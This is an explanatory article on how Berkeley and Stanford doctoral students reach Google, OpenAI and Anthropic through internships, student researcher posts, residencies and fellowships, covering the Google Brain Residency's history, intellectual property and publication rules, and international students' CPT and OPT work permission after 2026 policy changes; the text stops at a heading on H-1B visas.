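# Internships, Residencies and Fellowships as Routes from Berkeley and Stanford to Frontier AI Labs

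## From a Berkeley or Stanford doctorate to a frontier lab: the kinds of placement

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The term here covers Google (whose two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, merged in 2023), OpenAI and Anthropic. These labs often try researchers out for weeks or months before offering them a permanent job, through internships, student researcher posts, residencies and fellowships. Each type of placement admits different people, so someone partway through a doctorate at UC Berkeley or Stanford can apply for some but is ineligible for others.

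Some of each lab's researchers are in safety teams, which work on alignment (making a model pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its output), robustness, oversight, or tests for dangerous capabilities. To join one through a trial post, a doctoral student has to find a post that is open at the right point in the degree.

### How the doctorate runs

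A computer science doctorate in the United States takes five to six years. Stanford University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science* gives the programme length as six years. UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) gives a target of 11 semesters, or five and a half years, for the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences.

Doctoral students spend their first year taking courses and finding an adviser, the professor who supervises their research and decides when the thesis is ready. Stanford students work with one to three professors in rotation and should settle on one by the end of that year. Berkeley students have the same deadline, and those who miss it cannot continue in the programme. At Berkeley, the adviser is also generally the source of a student's summer funding.

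Examinations and remaining coursework take up much of the next two years. At Stanford a student should qualify as a candidate for the degree by the end of the second year, pass an examination in the intended thesis area by the spring of the third, and present a thesis proposal by the spring of the fourth. The student also writes papers during this time, which are much of the evidence a lab has when it chooses between applicants. Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027*, a posting for students in Canada, lists publication in major conferences or journals among its preferred qualifications.

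Most Berkeley students spend their summers, which are free of classes, on campus research paid by a professor's grant, while others spend one or more summers at an industrial or government laboratory. An adviser may suggest an internship for academic or financial reasons, though UC Berkeley's handbook warns that it could slow the student's own research. The handbook also tells new students that most advisers expect a pace of work that discourages a continuing job in industry, especially at the start of the degree. A placement during the doctorate therefore usually needs an adviser who is willing to let the student leave for a while.

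Students go to the labs partly for financial reasons. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) put doctoral stipends at about $40,000 a year, for up to seven years. An Anthropic fellow on the weekly stipend advertised for 2026 receives the equivalent of a year's doctoral stipend in under eleven weeks.

### When a lab can meet a student

People can work at a lab before starting a doctorate. Google takes bachelor's and master's students as student researchers, and its old residency took new graduates. In *Google Brain Residency Program*, Dean and Phillips (2017) quote Akosua Busia, who finished a bachelor's degree at Stanford in 2016 and became a resident the same year. People who enter this way may later start a doctorate with a contact at the lab, or may decide that they do not need the degree.

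Doctoral students are naturally placed to seek a lab placement once they have an adviser and some research to show, and they have the most opportunity near the end of the degree. In its summer 2027 posting, Google prefers applicants who are in their next-to-last year or will return to a degree afterwards. For a student in the next-to-last year, a summer at a lab can work as a long job interview, because both sides can discuss a permanent post that would start in about a year.

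The remaining chance comes after the student leaves the university, with or without the degree. A former student can then skip the trial and apply directly for a permanent job. *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page, reports that about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs and about half had no earlier machine learning experience. A doctorate is therefore common there but not required, and a student may reasonably wonder whether to finish.

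Most new computing PhDs go into industry, whether or not they have done a placement. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments recorded 2,093 new doctorates from US departments in its 2025 results. Of the 1,515 graduates whose next step the departments knew, 935 (61.7%) went into industry and 32.2% went into academia. Depending on how many of the other 578 took industry jobs, the industry share of all 2,093 could be anywhere from 45% to 72%.

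The figure for AI specialists is similar. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. Its chart shows 62.75% going to industry in 2024, although the text says 65%. Both surveys group frontier labs with every other company, so neither shows how many graduates reach Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They do provide a baseline for judging internships, since most graduates take jobs in industry anyway.

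The pool at the two universities is also small. Stanford HAI counts 103 doctorates at Berkeley and 95 at Stanford in 2024 in fields related to AI software, a broad category that includes applied mathematics. A programme that hired ten people a year from them would take a noticeable share of that pool.

### Four kinds of placement

An internship is a short paid job, usually about three months, for a student who will return to university. Google's research internship for doctoral students is full time and lasts 12 to 14 weeks. OpenAI's *Emerging Talent* lists internships alongside residencies and permanent jobs for people early in their careers.

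"Student researcher" is Google's name for a research post that an enrolled student holds on more flexible terms than a typical internship. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* asks for 12 to 24 weeks of in-person work at a Google office, at least four days a week. Google advertises these posts as paid internships, and they differ from ordinary ones mainly in timing. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* recruits for the autumn rather than the summer, and its length varies with the team and the student.

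One application puts the student in a pool for Google DeepMind, Google Research and other teams. Because the application does not go specifically to a safety team, a student interested in safety needs a host on one, meaning a staff researcher who wants the project done and will supervise it.

A residency is a fixed-term research post, usually of six to twelve months, meant to bring people into AI research. Residents don't have to be students. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* describes a six-month placement on one of the company's research teams, with experienced researchers as mentors.

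An external fellowship is a funded research project that lab staff mentor from a distance. The fellow is not the lab's employee and mostly works outside its internal systems. Anthropic has run one since 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in April 2026, to run from September 2026 until February 2027.

| Placement | Who may apply | Length | Employer | Access to internal models | Career stage |
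|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internship (Google) | Doctoral students, preferably in their next-to-last year or returning to the degree | 12–14 weeks, full time | Google | Possible; depends on the host team | During the doctorate, often late in it |
| Student researcher post (Google) | Enrolled bachelor's, master's and doctoral students | 12–24 weeks, at least four days a week | Google | Possible; the programme page promises none | Before or during the doctorate |
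| Residency (Google Brain, first group 2016) | Graduates from bachelor's to PhD level, and people from industry | 12 months | Google | Use of Google's research infrastructure | Before, after or in place of a doctorate |
| Residency (OpenAI, first group 2022) | People who do not yet work in AI; no enrolled students | 6 months | OpenAI | Work on active projects inside a research team | After university, or a change of career |
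| External fellowship (Anthropic, first group 2025) | People with a strong technical background who can work full time | 4 months (6 for the first group) | Not Anthropic; fellows receive a stipend | Little; mainly open-source models and public interfaces | Mainly mid-career, but open to any stage |

Access to internal models affects what a person can study and what the lab learns about that person. A resident on an active project may work with unreleased models and the lab's own training tools, and colleagues can see how well the resident uses both. An Anthropic fellow works mainly with models that anyone can download or query for a fee. The mentor sees how the fellow chooses experiments and writes up results, but learns much less about how the fellow would work in the company's codebase.

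### Programmes meant for other people

It is easy to assume that all of these programmes exist to recruit doctoral students in machine learning. Several do not.

Google launched the Brain Residency in October 2015 to start people's careers in machine learning research, and it largely served people who had no doctorate or came from another field. Dean and Phillips write that the first residents' degrees ranged from bachelor's to PhD, in subjects including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience, and that some residents had worked in industry for years. They give no count by degree, so "largely" is an inference mainly from the program's design. A fourth-year Berkeley student who already does machine learning research would have gained little from a year of learning to do it, and would have had to pause the degree for that year.

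OpenAI's Residency is more clearly aimed at people from outside AI. OpenAI announced it as a way in for researchers and engineers "who don't currently focus on artificial intelligence", and its research track asked for achievement in a field such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience. The Fortune article *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the programme's manager, Jackie Hehir, said three years later that residents are not people seeking PhDs in machine learning or AI. One former resident whom OpenAI presented at an information session had trained in mathematics and worked at hedge funds.

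Enrolled students cannot join the residency because residents are full-time employees, according to a copy of OpenAI's questions and answers on the listings site Granted AI. A Stanford student in machine learning therefore fails on both field and enrolment, while a physicist who has just finished a Stanford doctorate is close to the ideal applicant.

Anthropic writes on its careers page, "We don't currently offer internships." It may have offered them in the past, but a student looking for a summer post there now has only the Fellows Program, which is not an internship.

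When Anthropic launched that programme, it said the focus was on helping mid-career technical people move into AI safety research, though it accepted applicants at any stage. Fellows could keep up other obligations, such as coursework, if they still gave 40 hours a week to their project, which is a heavy load for a doctoral student. One of the 2026 groups was due to start in May and run for four months. Stanford's spring quarter lasts into June and Berkeley's autumn semester begins in late August, so a fellow from either university would miss part of a term. The fellowships also no longer always involve safety work. By mid-2026, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, safety was one of five workstreams, alongside security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

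### Why distance matters

Stanford is a few miles from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. This proximity matters most for work during term. Google requires four days a week in person, so a student from Michigan would have to move for the semester. A Stanford student working in Mountain View can keep the same flat and spend the fifth day on campus with their adviser.

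Berkeley has its own advantage in Constellation, which runs a shared workspace there for AI safety researchers. Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and hosts its Berkeley fellows, and Anthropic's mentors visit them there. A Berkeley student who becomes a fellow can therefore work near both the department and the people who may later recommend hiring them. Most of Anthropic's employees also live in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly.

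None of these placements is reserved for local students. Google also takes student researchers at offices elsewhere, OpenAI pays residents to move to San Francisco, and Anthropic has a second workspace for fellows in London and accepts remote fellows in the United States, Britain and Canada. Berkeley and Stanford students save the cost of moving and some time away from the degree. This helps most with a post that runs during term, and very little with a residency that requires students to have left the university.

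## The Google Brain Residency, 2016 onward

Jeff Dean, one of Google Brain's leaders, announced the residency on October 22, 2015, at BayLearn, a machine learning meeting in the Bay Area, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Google Brain*. The team worked mainly on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Interest in the technique was growing quickly, and Google said the programme was meant to meet a need for more researchers with hands-on experience. The first residents arrived in June 2016.

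### Getting in

Applicants needed a degree in a scientific, technical or mathematical subject, or equivalent experience. In *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, an email to a group for women in machine learning, Dean (2017) told current students that they "would need to graduate before the Residency begins." A third-year doctoral student at Stanford therefore could not take a year's leave for the residency, and had to either finish the doctorate first or leave with a master's.

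The application calendar suited people who were about to graduate. For the class of 2018, Google took applications from October 2, 2017 to January 8, 2018, held interviews in February and March, and promised answers by early April. Most American doctoral programmes take applications in December, with decisions due by mid-April. A final-year undergraduate at Berkeley could apply to both in the same winter and choose between them in the spring.

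Google also required a cover letter, which it did not for most jobs. Lee and Eysenbach (2019), in *Writing Google AI residency letter*, explain how to write one. Both had been residents in 2017–18. Recruiters read the letter first, along with the applicant's CV and transcript, and Google AI researchers then reviewed the applications that passed. The letter for the 2019 class had to answer three questions:

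- What are the applicant's main research interests, and why do they matter?
- How would the residency help the applicant to pursue them?
- What made an open-ended project that the applicant had worked on difficult, and how did the applicant deal with it? (A critique of a machine learning paper would do instead.)

Lee and Eysenbach tell applicants to show a solid grounding in programming and mathematics, and some understanding of how uncertain research is. They also think, though Google published no such rule, that what a person would add to the Google AI community counts at least as much as technical skill. Their advice does not go past the letter to the interviews, and Google's Q&A page gives the interview dates without describing the interviews.

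Dean (2017) reported in *The Google Brain Team* that more than 2,200 people applied for the first 27 places. Google therefore admitted about 1.2% of applicants. Its posts about later classes give no applicant numbers.

Google profiled six residents on the programme's website in 2017–18. Two had doctorates, one in epidemiology and one in theoretical physics. Two had master's degrees in computer science, one had spent several years in industry, and one had dropped out of college to start a company. None had come from a doctorate in machine learning, but Google chose these six to advertise the programme, so they may be more varied than the whole class.

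### The twelve months

Google admitted people before it matched them with mentors. This helped applicants with no contacts in the field, since they did not first have to find a researcher who wanted them.

New residents spent two weeks in company orientation and introductory deep learning classes. Each then had a week to complete a short project, while residents and staff began deciding on the longer projects. Residents could choose a longer project from a list that researchers had proposed or suggest a new one. Their mentor depended on the project. Residents could have more than one mentor at a time, and mentors changed as projects ended, so several researchers could see the same resident's work over the year.

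Colin Raffel joined in 2016, straight after a doctorate on machine learning for music, and found the daily routine much like a doctoral student's. Raffel read papers for an hour or two each morning, spent the rest of the day writing code for experiments, and reported to several people who acted as advisers. The main difference was scale. Brain had hundreds of staff, so someone in the building had usually worked on whatever problem came up. A resident could also run an experiment on dozens or even hundreds of graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, whereas Raffel had spent a lot of time as a doctoral student trying to get more performance from a single one.

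According to the same account, a full year gave Raffel time to build on a first project that had done badly. The project was a model meant to find structure in a sequence, such as speech, by deciding which parts to keep. On a standard speech test it got about 30% of the sounds wrong, compared with about 17% for the best systems, and Raffel wrote it up as a short workshop paper. Raffel then turned the idea into a method that lets a model start producing output while the input is still arriving. Google teams already had software for this kind of task, so Raffel could build the method into four existing codebases and test it on different problems. This work led to a paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

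A three-month intern might well have had to stop after the first attempt failed. Google could also see how Raffel responded to a bad result and how he worked in other people's code, both of which are hard to judge from a list of publications.

Seven months into the program, the first class of residents had submitted 21 papers to conferences. By July 2017, it had published more than 30 and had another 18 under review, according to *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017). Many of these papers had permanent staff as co-authors, so the totals don't show what the residents could have done alone.

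The residency also took people who were not new to the field. Raffel already knew how to do machine learning research and had planned to take a university postdoc before choosing Brain. The residency worked as a well-equipped postdoc for someone who had just finished a doctorate in machine learning, but it was closed to anyone still working on one.

### Growth and an unannounced end

The second class, which started in July 2017, had 35 residents. In January 2018 Google (2018) reported that it had opened the programme to research groups outside Brain and renamed it the Google AI Residency. Applicants for that year's class could join Brain, the Machine Perception group or Google AI's New York office, and Google planned to place residents in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Montreal and Toronto as well as Mountain View. In October 2018 the programme's manager, Phing Lee (2018), invited applications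 for a fourth class.

A year later the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019), which does not say whether they all belonged to one class. Either way, the residency had roughly tripled since 2017 and spread beyond Mountain View, where the first class worked. By 2019 a graduate in Toronto could become a resident without moving to California, so whatever advantage Stanford and Berkeley students had from living nearby had shrunk.

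Meckley also announced that future residents could extend their year to 18 months, so Google still expected to take a fifth class, due in 2020. It is unclear what happened after that. Google has made no known public statement on when or why it stopped taking residents, and the programme's old website still carries text from the 2018 cycle, including a notice that applications for 2019 will open in the autumn.

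Reuters' *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'* (2021) reported that Google would close its Engineering Residency, a programme for entry-level engineers from underrepresented backgrounds, after participants complained of "systemic pay inequities." The AI Residency was a separate programme, and nothing in the story suggests that it closed at the same time or over the same complaint.

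Google's student programmes, including those at Google DeepMind, are open only to enrolled students, so they offer recent graduates nothing like the residency. Someone who had just finished a physics doctorate at Berkeley could have applied for the residency in 2018 but would be ineligible for the student programmes today.

### Into doctoral programmes as well as out of them

The residency seems to have been more than a recruiting scheme, since many residents stayed at Google but a good number went on to universities. Metz and Liu, residents in the first class, wrote in July 2017 that many of their classmates were staying at Brain as full-time employees, while others were starting doctorates at Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell, Oxford, New York University, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon. Six months later Google confirmed that most of those who left had gone on to doctoral programmes.

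Google did not publish the numbers needed to calculate a conversion rate, the share of participants whom the lab later hired full-time. If at least one resident went to each of the seven universities listed, at most 20 of the 27 (74%) stayed, and the true figure could be well below that. Google's later posts are vaguer. Meckley wrote only that many residents had become full-time Google researchers and that others had gone to doctoral programmes, universities, non-profits and industry.

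Stanford and Berkeley probably gained only a few students each from a class of 27. One was Melody Guan, who had studied statistics, physics and chemistry and had little programming experience before the residency. Guan had planned to do a doctorate in statistics but, in the account that Metz and Liu quote, credits the year at Brain with the decision to enter Stanford's computer science programme instead. This is a reasonably clear case of the residency changing what someone did next. In most cases selection is just as likely an explanation, because Google picked people who already wanted research careers, and many of them might have started a doctorate in machine learning anyway.

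The residency's timing made it easy to go on to a doctorate. A resident who arrived in June or July could apply to doctoral programs in December with half a year of research, and perhaps a paper under review and a letter from a well-known researcher at Google. The residency ended the following summer, just before the academic year began. Eysenbach took this path and went to Carnegie Mellon, while Katherine Lee stayed at Google AI. Former residents who started doctorates could also return later through Google's positions for enrolled students.

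Some people did move the other way, from the two universities to Google. One was Akosua Busia, the Stanford graduate in the first class. The Org's career summary *Daniel Freeman* lists a Berkeley doctorate in physics and several posts at Google between 2018 and 2023, including AI Resident. Neither was a machine learning doctoral student whom Google was trying out before graduation. Brain had internships for such students. In 2016 it hosted 46 student interns, most of them doctoral students, and 27 new residents. In 2017 it hosted more than 100 interns and 35 new residents.

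### What the residency did for safety research

Nothing in the programme's design favoured safety. None of the three questions in the cover letter concerned it, and residents chose projects from across machine learning. The first class worked on robotics, translation, genetics, music and neural network design, among other things. Dean and Phillips did not mention safety when they described the fields in which residents could find a mentor.

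Some Brain researchers were interested in AI safety. In 2016 members of the team and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out specific research problems. Dean's review of that year also counts the privacy of training data as a safety topic, and discusses fairness alongside it. A resident who wanted to work on safety could probably find a mentor, but had to look for one.

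Some residents worked on problems related to AI safety. In a post on the second class, Google (2018) highlighted a study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. The study found that these altered images can also fool people who see them only briefly. Another project from that class taught a simulated robot to avoid actions it could not undo. The residents Google profiled at the time included Jacob Buckman, who had worked on resisting adversarial examples, and Sara Hooker, who was working on transparency, security and privacy. Residents in the third class helped develop a better way for a model to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data.

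Titles can make this work look more common than it was. Two papers by the first residents appeared at a 2016 workshop on "adversarial training". Both were about generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by having two networks compete, although the workshop's title sounds like robustness research.

A few former residents later worked on robustness, interpretability or alignment at a frontier lab. The three below have described their careers publicly, and their cases cannot be used to estimate what share of residents went on to do this work.

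Raffel moved towards safety soonest. After the residency, Raffel stayed at Brain as a research scientist in a group led by Ian Goodfellow, and expected to spend much of the time on machine learning security and adversarial training (here, making models harder to fool). Raffel had arrived with a background in music and sequences, so the residency probably changed the direction of Raffel's career. It was an introduction to Brain, which happened to have a group working on robustness. However, the account dates from the start of the new job, so it describes planned work rather than results.

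Stanislav Fort has the clearest link to an alignment team. Fort reports starting and leading five projects at Google Brain as an AI Resident, and later working on Anthropic's Alignment team and on its Claude model. Fort has also worked on security, safety and interpretability at Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Fort, Stanislav* lists several papers on adversarial attacks and robustness between 2024 and 2026, including one on how attacks on language models scale, which fits this description. The residency's contribution is hard to judge because Fort was also a research intern at DeepMind, where the topics included robustness to unfamiliar data, and that internship may have mattered as much.

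Daniel Johnson came to interpretability more slowly. Johnson joined Google Brain as an AI Resident in 2019 and stayed at Google until 2024. Earlier projects included generative models for music and a programming language for building unusual models. At Google DeepMind, Johnson released Penzai and Treescope, two tools that let researchers look inside a trained neural network, change parts of it and see the effect. Johnson hoped they would make it easier to study how networks work and to steer them towards safe behaviour. Google DeepMind was formed in a merger in 2023, so the tools came out several years after Johnson started the residency. By then Johnson had long been a regular employee, and any influence from the residency was indirect, through bringing Johnson into the company.

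Freeman's career comes closest to the route from Berkeley to a frontier lab's safety team, but it is unclear whether Freeman works on safety. After the Berkeley doctorate and almost six years at Google, Freeman joined Anthropic in November 2023 as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that does not identify a team.

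## Internships and student researcher posts at Google during the doctorate

The Google Brain Residency was closed to enrolled students, so doctoral students reached Google's research teams through summer internships and, more recently, student researcher posts. The difference between the two matters to students who hope to be hired afterwards, because Google describes the student researcher programme as "non-conversion eligible" in its autumn 2026 posting and says it is for students who will not be seeking full-time work immediately after it.

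### Applications and hosts

The formal route starts on Google's careers site. To apply for the autumn 2026 student researcher posts, a doctoral student needed only a CV and a transcript. Google advertised the posts in July, reviewed applications as they arrived, and planned to close applications on November 27, or earlier if the projects filled up. Since the posts started between August and December, a student who waited until the deadline would have missed most of the start dates.

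Google then looks for a project that fits the student. The hours, length and location depend on what the project needs, so the host has a lot of influence over them. Google warns summer applicants that an answer can take more than 90 days, and that if they have heard nothing after three months, it has probably chosen other people for that role. Recruiters may still contact them about a different project.

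There is also an informal route, in which a Google researcher who knows a student's papers or adviser asks for that student by name. The student still applies through the website, but someone at Google already wants the application to succeed. The host has about three months to get a result and would rather not spend the first month teaching the basics, so a student who has already published on the same problem is a much safer choice than an unknown applicant with a good transcript.

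Teams sometimes look for students themselves. Google DeepMind used its undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* to gauge interest in London internships on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. It asked students for a Google Scholar link, their most exciting recent project, and a project by someone else that they had enjoyed reading about. These questions are close to what a host would want to know, and the general application doesn't ask them directly. A form like this is also more useful than the general pool for a student interested in safety.

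Berkeley and Stanford students have an advantage on the informal route because some of their professors have also worked at Google. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford both did robotics research at Google while they were professors. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. These professors' students can hear about a project before Google advertises it. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, since a professor may both decide when a student is ready to graduate and benefit from the student's work at the company. Universities generally expect professors to disclose outside posts for this reason.

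### How the two posts differ

Google still runs the summer internship, which is the older arrangement. The two postings for doctoral students in the United States differ mainly in timing and in what may follow.

| | Student researcher, autumn 2026 | Research intern, summer 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August to December | Summer; Google prefers students who are free for 12 weeks outside term |
| Hours and length | Depend on the project and host | Full time, 12–14 weeks |
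| Intended applicant | A student who will not seek a full-time job straight afterwards | A student in the next-to-last year |
| Direct move to a permanent job | Ruled out | Not ruled out, but not promised |
| Advertised base pay, as an annual rate | $118,000–157,000 | $118,000–157,000 |

At these rates, a 12-week internship pays roughly $27,000 to $36,000 before tax. That is most of a year's doctoral stipend, so the internship is attractive even to students who don't want to work at Google permanently.

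Google's descriptions of the student researcher post differ on attendance. A Google DeepMind page for the 2025–26 cycle requires at least four days a week in person. The autumn 2026 posting, which covers the wider pool of Google teams, allows remote work and other schedules if the host agrees. A student should therefore settle the schedule with the host before making plans, and a DeepMind host is likely to want at least four days in person.

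A longer post is better for research. Twelve weeks is enough for one set of experiments if nothing goes badly wrong, while 24 weeks, DeepMind's maximum, gives the student time to start again if the first attempt fails. But a 24-week post that begins in late September runs into March, taking up Stanford's autumn quarter and most of its winter quarter.

The ban on conversion applies to a direct move from the post to a job. The posting doesn't bar former student researchers from applying for a permanent job later, with a paper written at Google and a host who can recommend them. But the ban makes the summer internship the more natural trial for hiring.

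### From a project to a job

Finn worked on video prediction as a doctoral student at Berkeley with Levine, one of Finn's advisers, who also worked at Google Brain. They wanted a robot to predict what its camera would see after it pushed an object. The researchers recorded about 59,000 pushes using a set of Google's robot arms, which could push objects all day. Few university labs could have collected that much data.

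Finn trained a model to predict how the pixels in one video frame would move in the next, given the robot's action. The model learned from raw video, so nobody had to label the objects. Finn, Levine and Ian Goodfellow published the work in 2016 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In a follow-up paper, Finn and Levine used the model to help a robot plan its pushes. The robot compared the predicted results of many possible pushes and chose the one most likely to move an object to the right place.

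Finn completed the doctorate in 2018 with a dissertation on a different subject, worked at Google Brain as a research scientist, and joined the Stanford faculty in 2019. The internship gave Finn data and equipment that Berkeley did not have. It is much harder to say whether the internship led to the job, because Levine already connected Finn to both institutions and Finn had other well-known papers by then.

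A returning student generally still has to interview. Google does not publish a fixed list of interviews for former research interns, and practice differs between teams. An applicant for a research scientist job usually gives a talk on their work, discusses research with several staff members, writes code, and answers questions about teamwork. The internship helps most with the research talk, since the student can present a project that the audience already understands. The host's written opinion also goes into the applicant's file, but Google has traditionally left the final decision to people outside the hiring team, so a host cannot offer the student a job on their own authority.

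Google publishes no current figures for how many doctoral students hold either kind of post or how many receive a permanent offer. The closest official numbers are the Brain team's intern counts for 2016 and 2017, which don't show the interns' universities or what they did afterwards. A conversion rate therefore can't be calculated for Google's doctoral interns, let alone for those from Berkeley and Stanford who wanted to join a safety team.

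### Research agreements, leave and ownership

Students at both universities can work with Google researchers without becoming interns. At Berkeley, they can do so through the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR), whose BAIR Open Research Commons pairs students and professors with researchers from member companies. Google was an early member. They work together on joint projects and intend to publish the results openly. The student stays at Berkeley, and the company researcher sees how the student works, sometimes for longer than a summer.

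Stanford relies more on industrial affiliate programmes. A company pays a lab or department an annual fee in return for invitations to research meetings, contact with professors, and chances to meet students. The fee does not buy ownership of the research. Students benefit mainly from introductions, since a conversation after a talk at an affiliates' meeting can lead to the informal route described above. The company usually learns much less about a student this way than through a joint project, because its researchers hear about finished work and don't see the student doing it.

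A summer internship normally requires no leave from the university. For a post during term, the student can either stay registered and fit the job around the degree, or take a leave and give up university funding for a while. Both Google postings require current enrolment, so a student considering a leave should ask whether Google will still accept them. A leave is rarely practical for international students, because their permission to work during the degree depends on being registered.

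Ownership also depends on where the student does the work. An intern is Google's employee and normally assigns inventions made in the job to the company. Stanford and Berkeley have claims on inventions from university research. The practical solution is to keep company and university work separate by not running Google's experiments on a campus cluster or taking Google's code back to the lab. If the student wants to continue the project as part of the thesis, Google must first agree to release the material the student needs.

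A Stanford case shows how signing two agreements can lead to a dispute over who owns an invention. In the late 1980s, Stanford researcher Mark Holodniy promised to assign future inventions to the university. He then went to the company Cetus to learn a new laboratory technique, and signed a visitor's agreement that immediately assigned related inventions to Cetus. The work led to a way of measuring HIV in blood. Roche later bought that part of Cetus's business, Stanford sued Roche, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled against Stanford. The wording of the agreements mattered because Stanford had only a promise to assign, while Cetus already had an assignment. A student who moves between a campus lab and a company faces the same kind of problem, although Holodniy was not an intern.

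Publication can matter even more to a doctoral student than ownership. When a company sponsors research at Stanford or Berkeley, the university generally lets the sponsor delay a paper only briefly, to check for confidential information or to file for a patent. These limits don't apply to an internship because the student is doing Google's research, and Google must approve the paper before submission. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its approval process and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. A student who interns a year before graduating could have to apply for jobs before the best evidence of their work is published, so it is worth asking the host about publication before agreeing on a topic.

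### Permission to work during the degree

Most international doctoral students in the United States hold F-1 status and need specific permission to work off campus. For internships, they have mostly used Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which the university authorises as part of the student's course of study. CPT became much more restricted in August 2026.

Stanford University's *Curricular Practical Training (CPT)* sets out the rules as they stood in July 2026. Students whose degree did not require an internship could enrol in a departmental CPT course that gave credit for one. CPT allowed full-time work in the summer but no more than 20 hours a week during term. The permitted dates for summer 2026 ran from June 11 to September 21, a little over 14 weeks, which was only just long enough for a standard Google internship.

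Student researcher posts of four days a week, or about 32 hours, were well over Stanford's limit during term. Many doctoral students support themselves with half-time research or teaching assistantships, and they could not use CPT during term at all. Students who had finished their coursework could use it only if they needed the work to complete their thesis. This rule affected students near the end of the degree, the group Google's summer internship is meant for.

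On August 12, 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) warned universities that officials who wrongly authorised CPT could be personally liable, and that a university could lose the right to enrol international students. Berkeley's international office responded by suspending applications for CPT based on course credit, according to the Daily Nexus article *UC Berkeley suspends international student work authorization program following I.C.E. threats*. Further federal guidance came on August 24. According to the University of Illinois, universities can now approve CPT only when every student in the curriculum must do the training, whatever their citizenship, and can no longer approve it for an elective course.

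The guidance also applies to Stanford. A Google internship is optional for an American doctoral student in computer science, so it seems unlikely to qualify for an international classmate in the same programme. After the second notice, Berkeley made its pause indefinite, and UCLA and UC Santa Barbara also stopped taking applications, according to New University's *UCI reviews international student work program following second ICE memo* (2026). USC's *Curricular Practical Training (CPT)*, which reflects the new guidance, excludes optional internships and requires a cooperative agreement between the university and the employer.

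The main alternative is to use Optional Practical Training (OPT) before graduation. Most students save OPT for their first job after the degree, because they get only 12 months of it at each degree level. Stanford University's *Pre-completion OPT* explains that full-time work before graduation uses up this allowance at the full rate and part-time work at half the rate. US Citizenship and Immigration Services must also approve OPT, whereas Stanford could process a CPT request itself in one or two weeks. An applicant who hears from Google in late spring may not have enough time to get that approval.

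An internship outside the United States would not require American work permission. Google DeepMind's London office is one possibility, but the student would need permission to work in Britain and might have visa trouble when returning to the United States.

### How internships affect work after the degree

According to Stanford University's *Optional Practical Training (OPT)*, a graduate in a scientific or technical field can usually add a 24-month STEM extension to the 12 months of OPT, which allows up to three years of work in total. The employer must sign a training plan and actually employ the graduate. It must also tell the university within five business days if the graduate leaves, according to Stanford University's *STEM Extension for OPT (STEM OPT)*. A permanent job at Google meets these conditions more easily than a fellowship in which the lab is not the employer.

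A student who does 12 months or more of full-time CPT loses OPT at that degree level, including the STEM extension. Part-time CPT doesn't count towards the 12 months.

A hypothetical international student at Stanford works full time at Google for 12 weeks in each of two summers, and 20 hours a week during a nine-month academic year. The student has a fellowship instead of an assistantship, so Stanford's old rules would have allowed the part-time work. The two columns below show the same jobs under CPT and pre-completion OPT.

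| Work at Google | Months counted towards the 12-month CPT limit | Months deducted from the OPT allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First summer, 12 weeks full time | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Second summer, 12 weeks full time | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Nine months part time | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 10 |
| OPT left after the degree | 12 months | 2 months |
| With the STEM extension | Up to 36 months | Up to 26 months |

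Under CPT the student stays far below the limit and keeps the full three years. If the student has to use OPT for everything, only two months remain after graduation. The STEM extension could still add two years, but the student would have to find a qualifying job and apply within those two months. The August 2026 change therefore means that even when international students can still do internships, each month at Google before the degree leaves them one month less to work there afterwards.

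A long student researcher post would have brought the student closer to the CPT limit. If a university had let the student replace the part-time year with 24 weeks at four days a week, the student would have had 48 weeks of full-time CPT, or about 11 months, because more than 20 hours a week counts as full time. A third summer would then have taken the total to almost 14 months, and the student would have lost all three years of work permission.

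OPT may soon become much more expensive. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published by the Department of Homeland Security in October, proposes a charge of $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Universities would have to pay, and *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of them objected that they could not afford it. They also argued that passing the charge on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system. The proposal's wording appears broad enough to cover OPT used for a summer internship. If so, one summer at Google followed by a job there could cost at least $100,000 in fees, and a university would have good reason to discourage the internship.

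UE, a union that represents graduate workers, reported in *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026) that the fee was not yet final on November 24. The article is mainly about another threat, a federal rule that would have limited international students to four years in the country. A normal doctorate takes longer than that, even without a term away at a company. A court postponed the rule in September, the day before it was due to take effect, and a federal court overturned it on November 16.

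### H-1B visas and their fees

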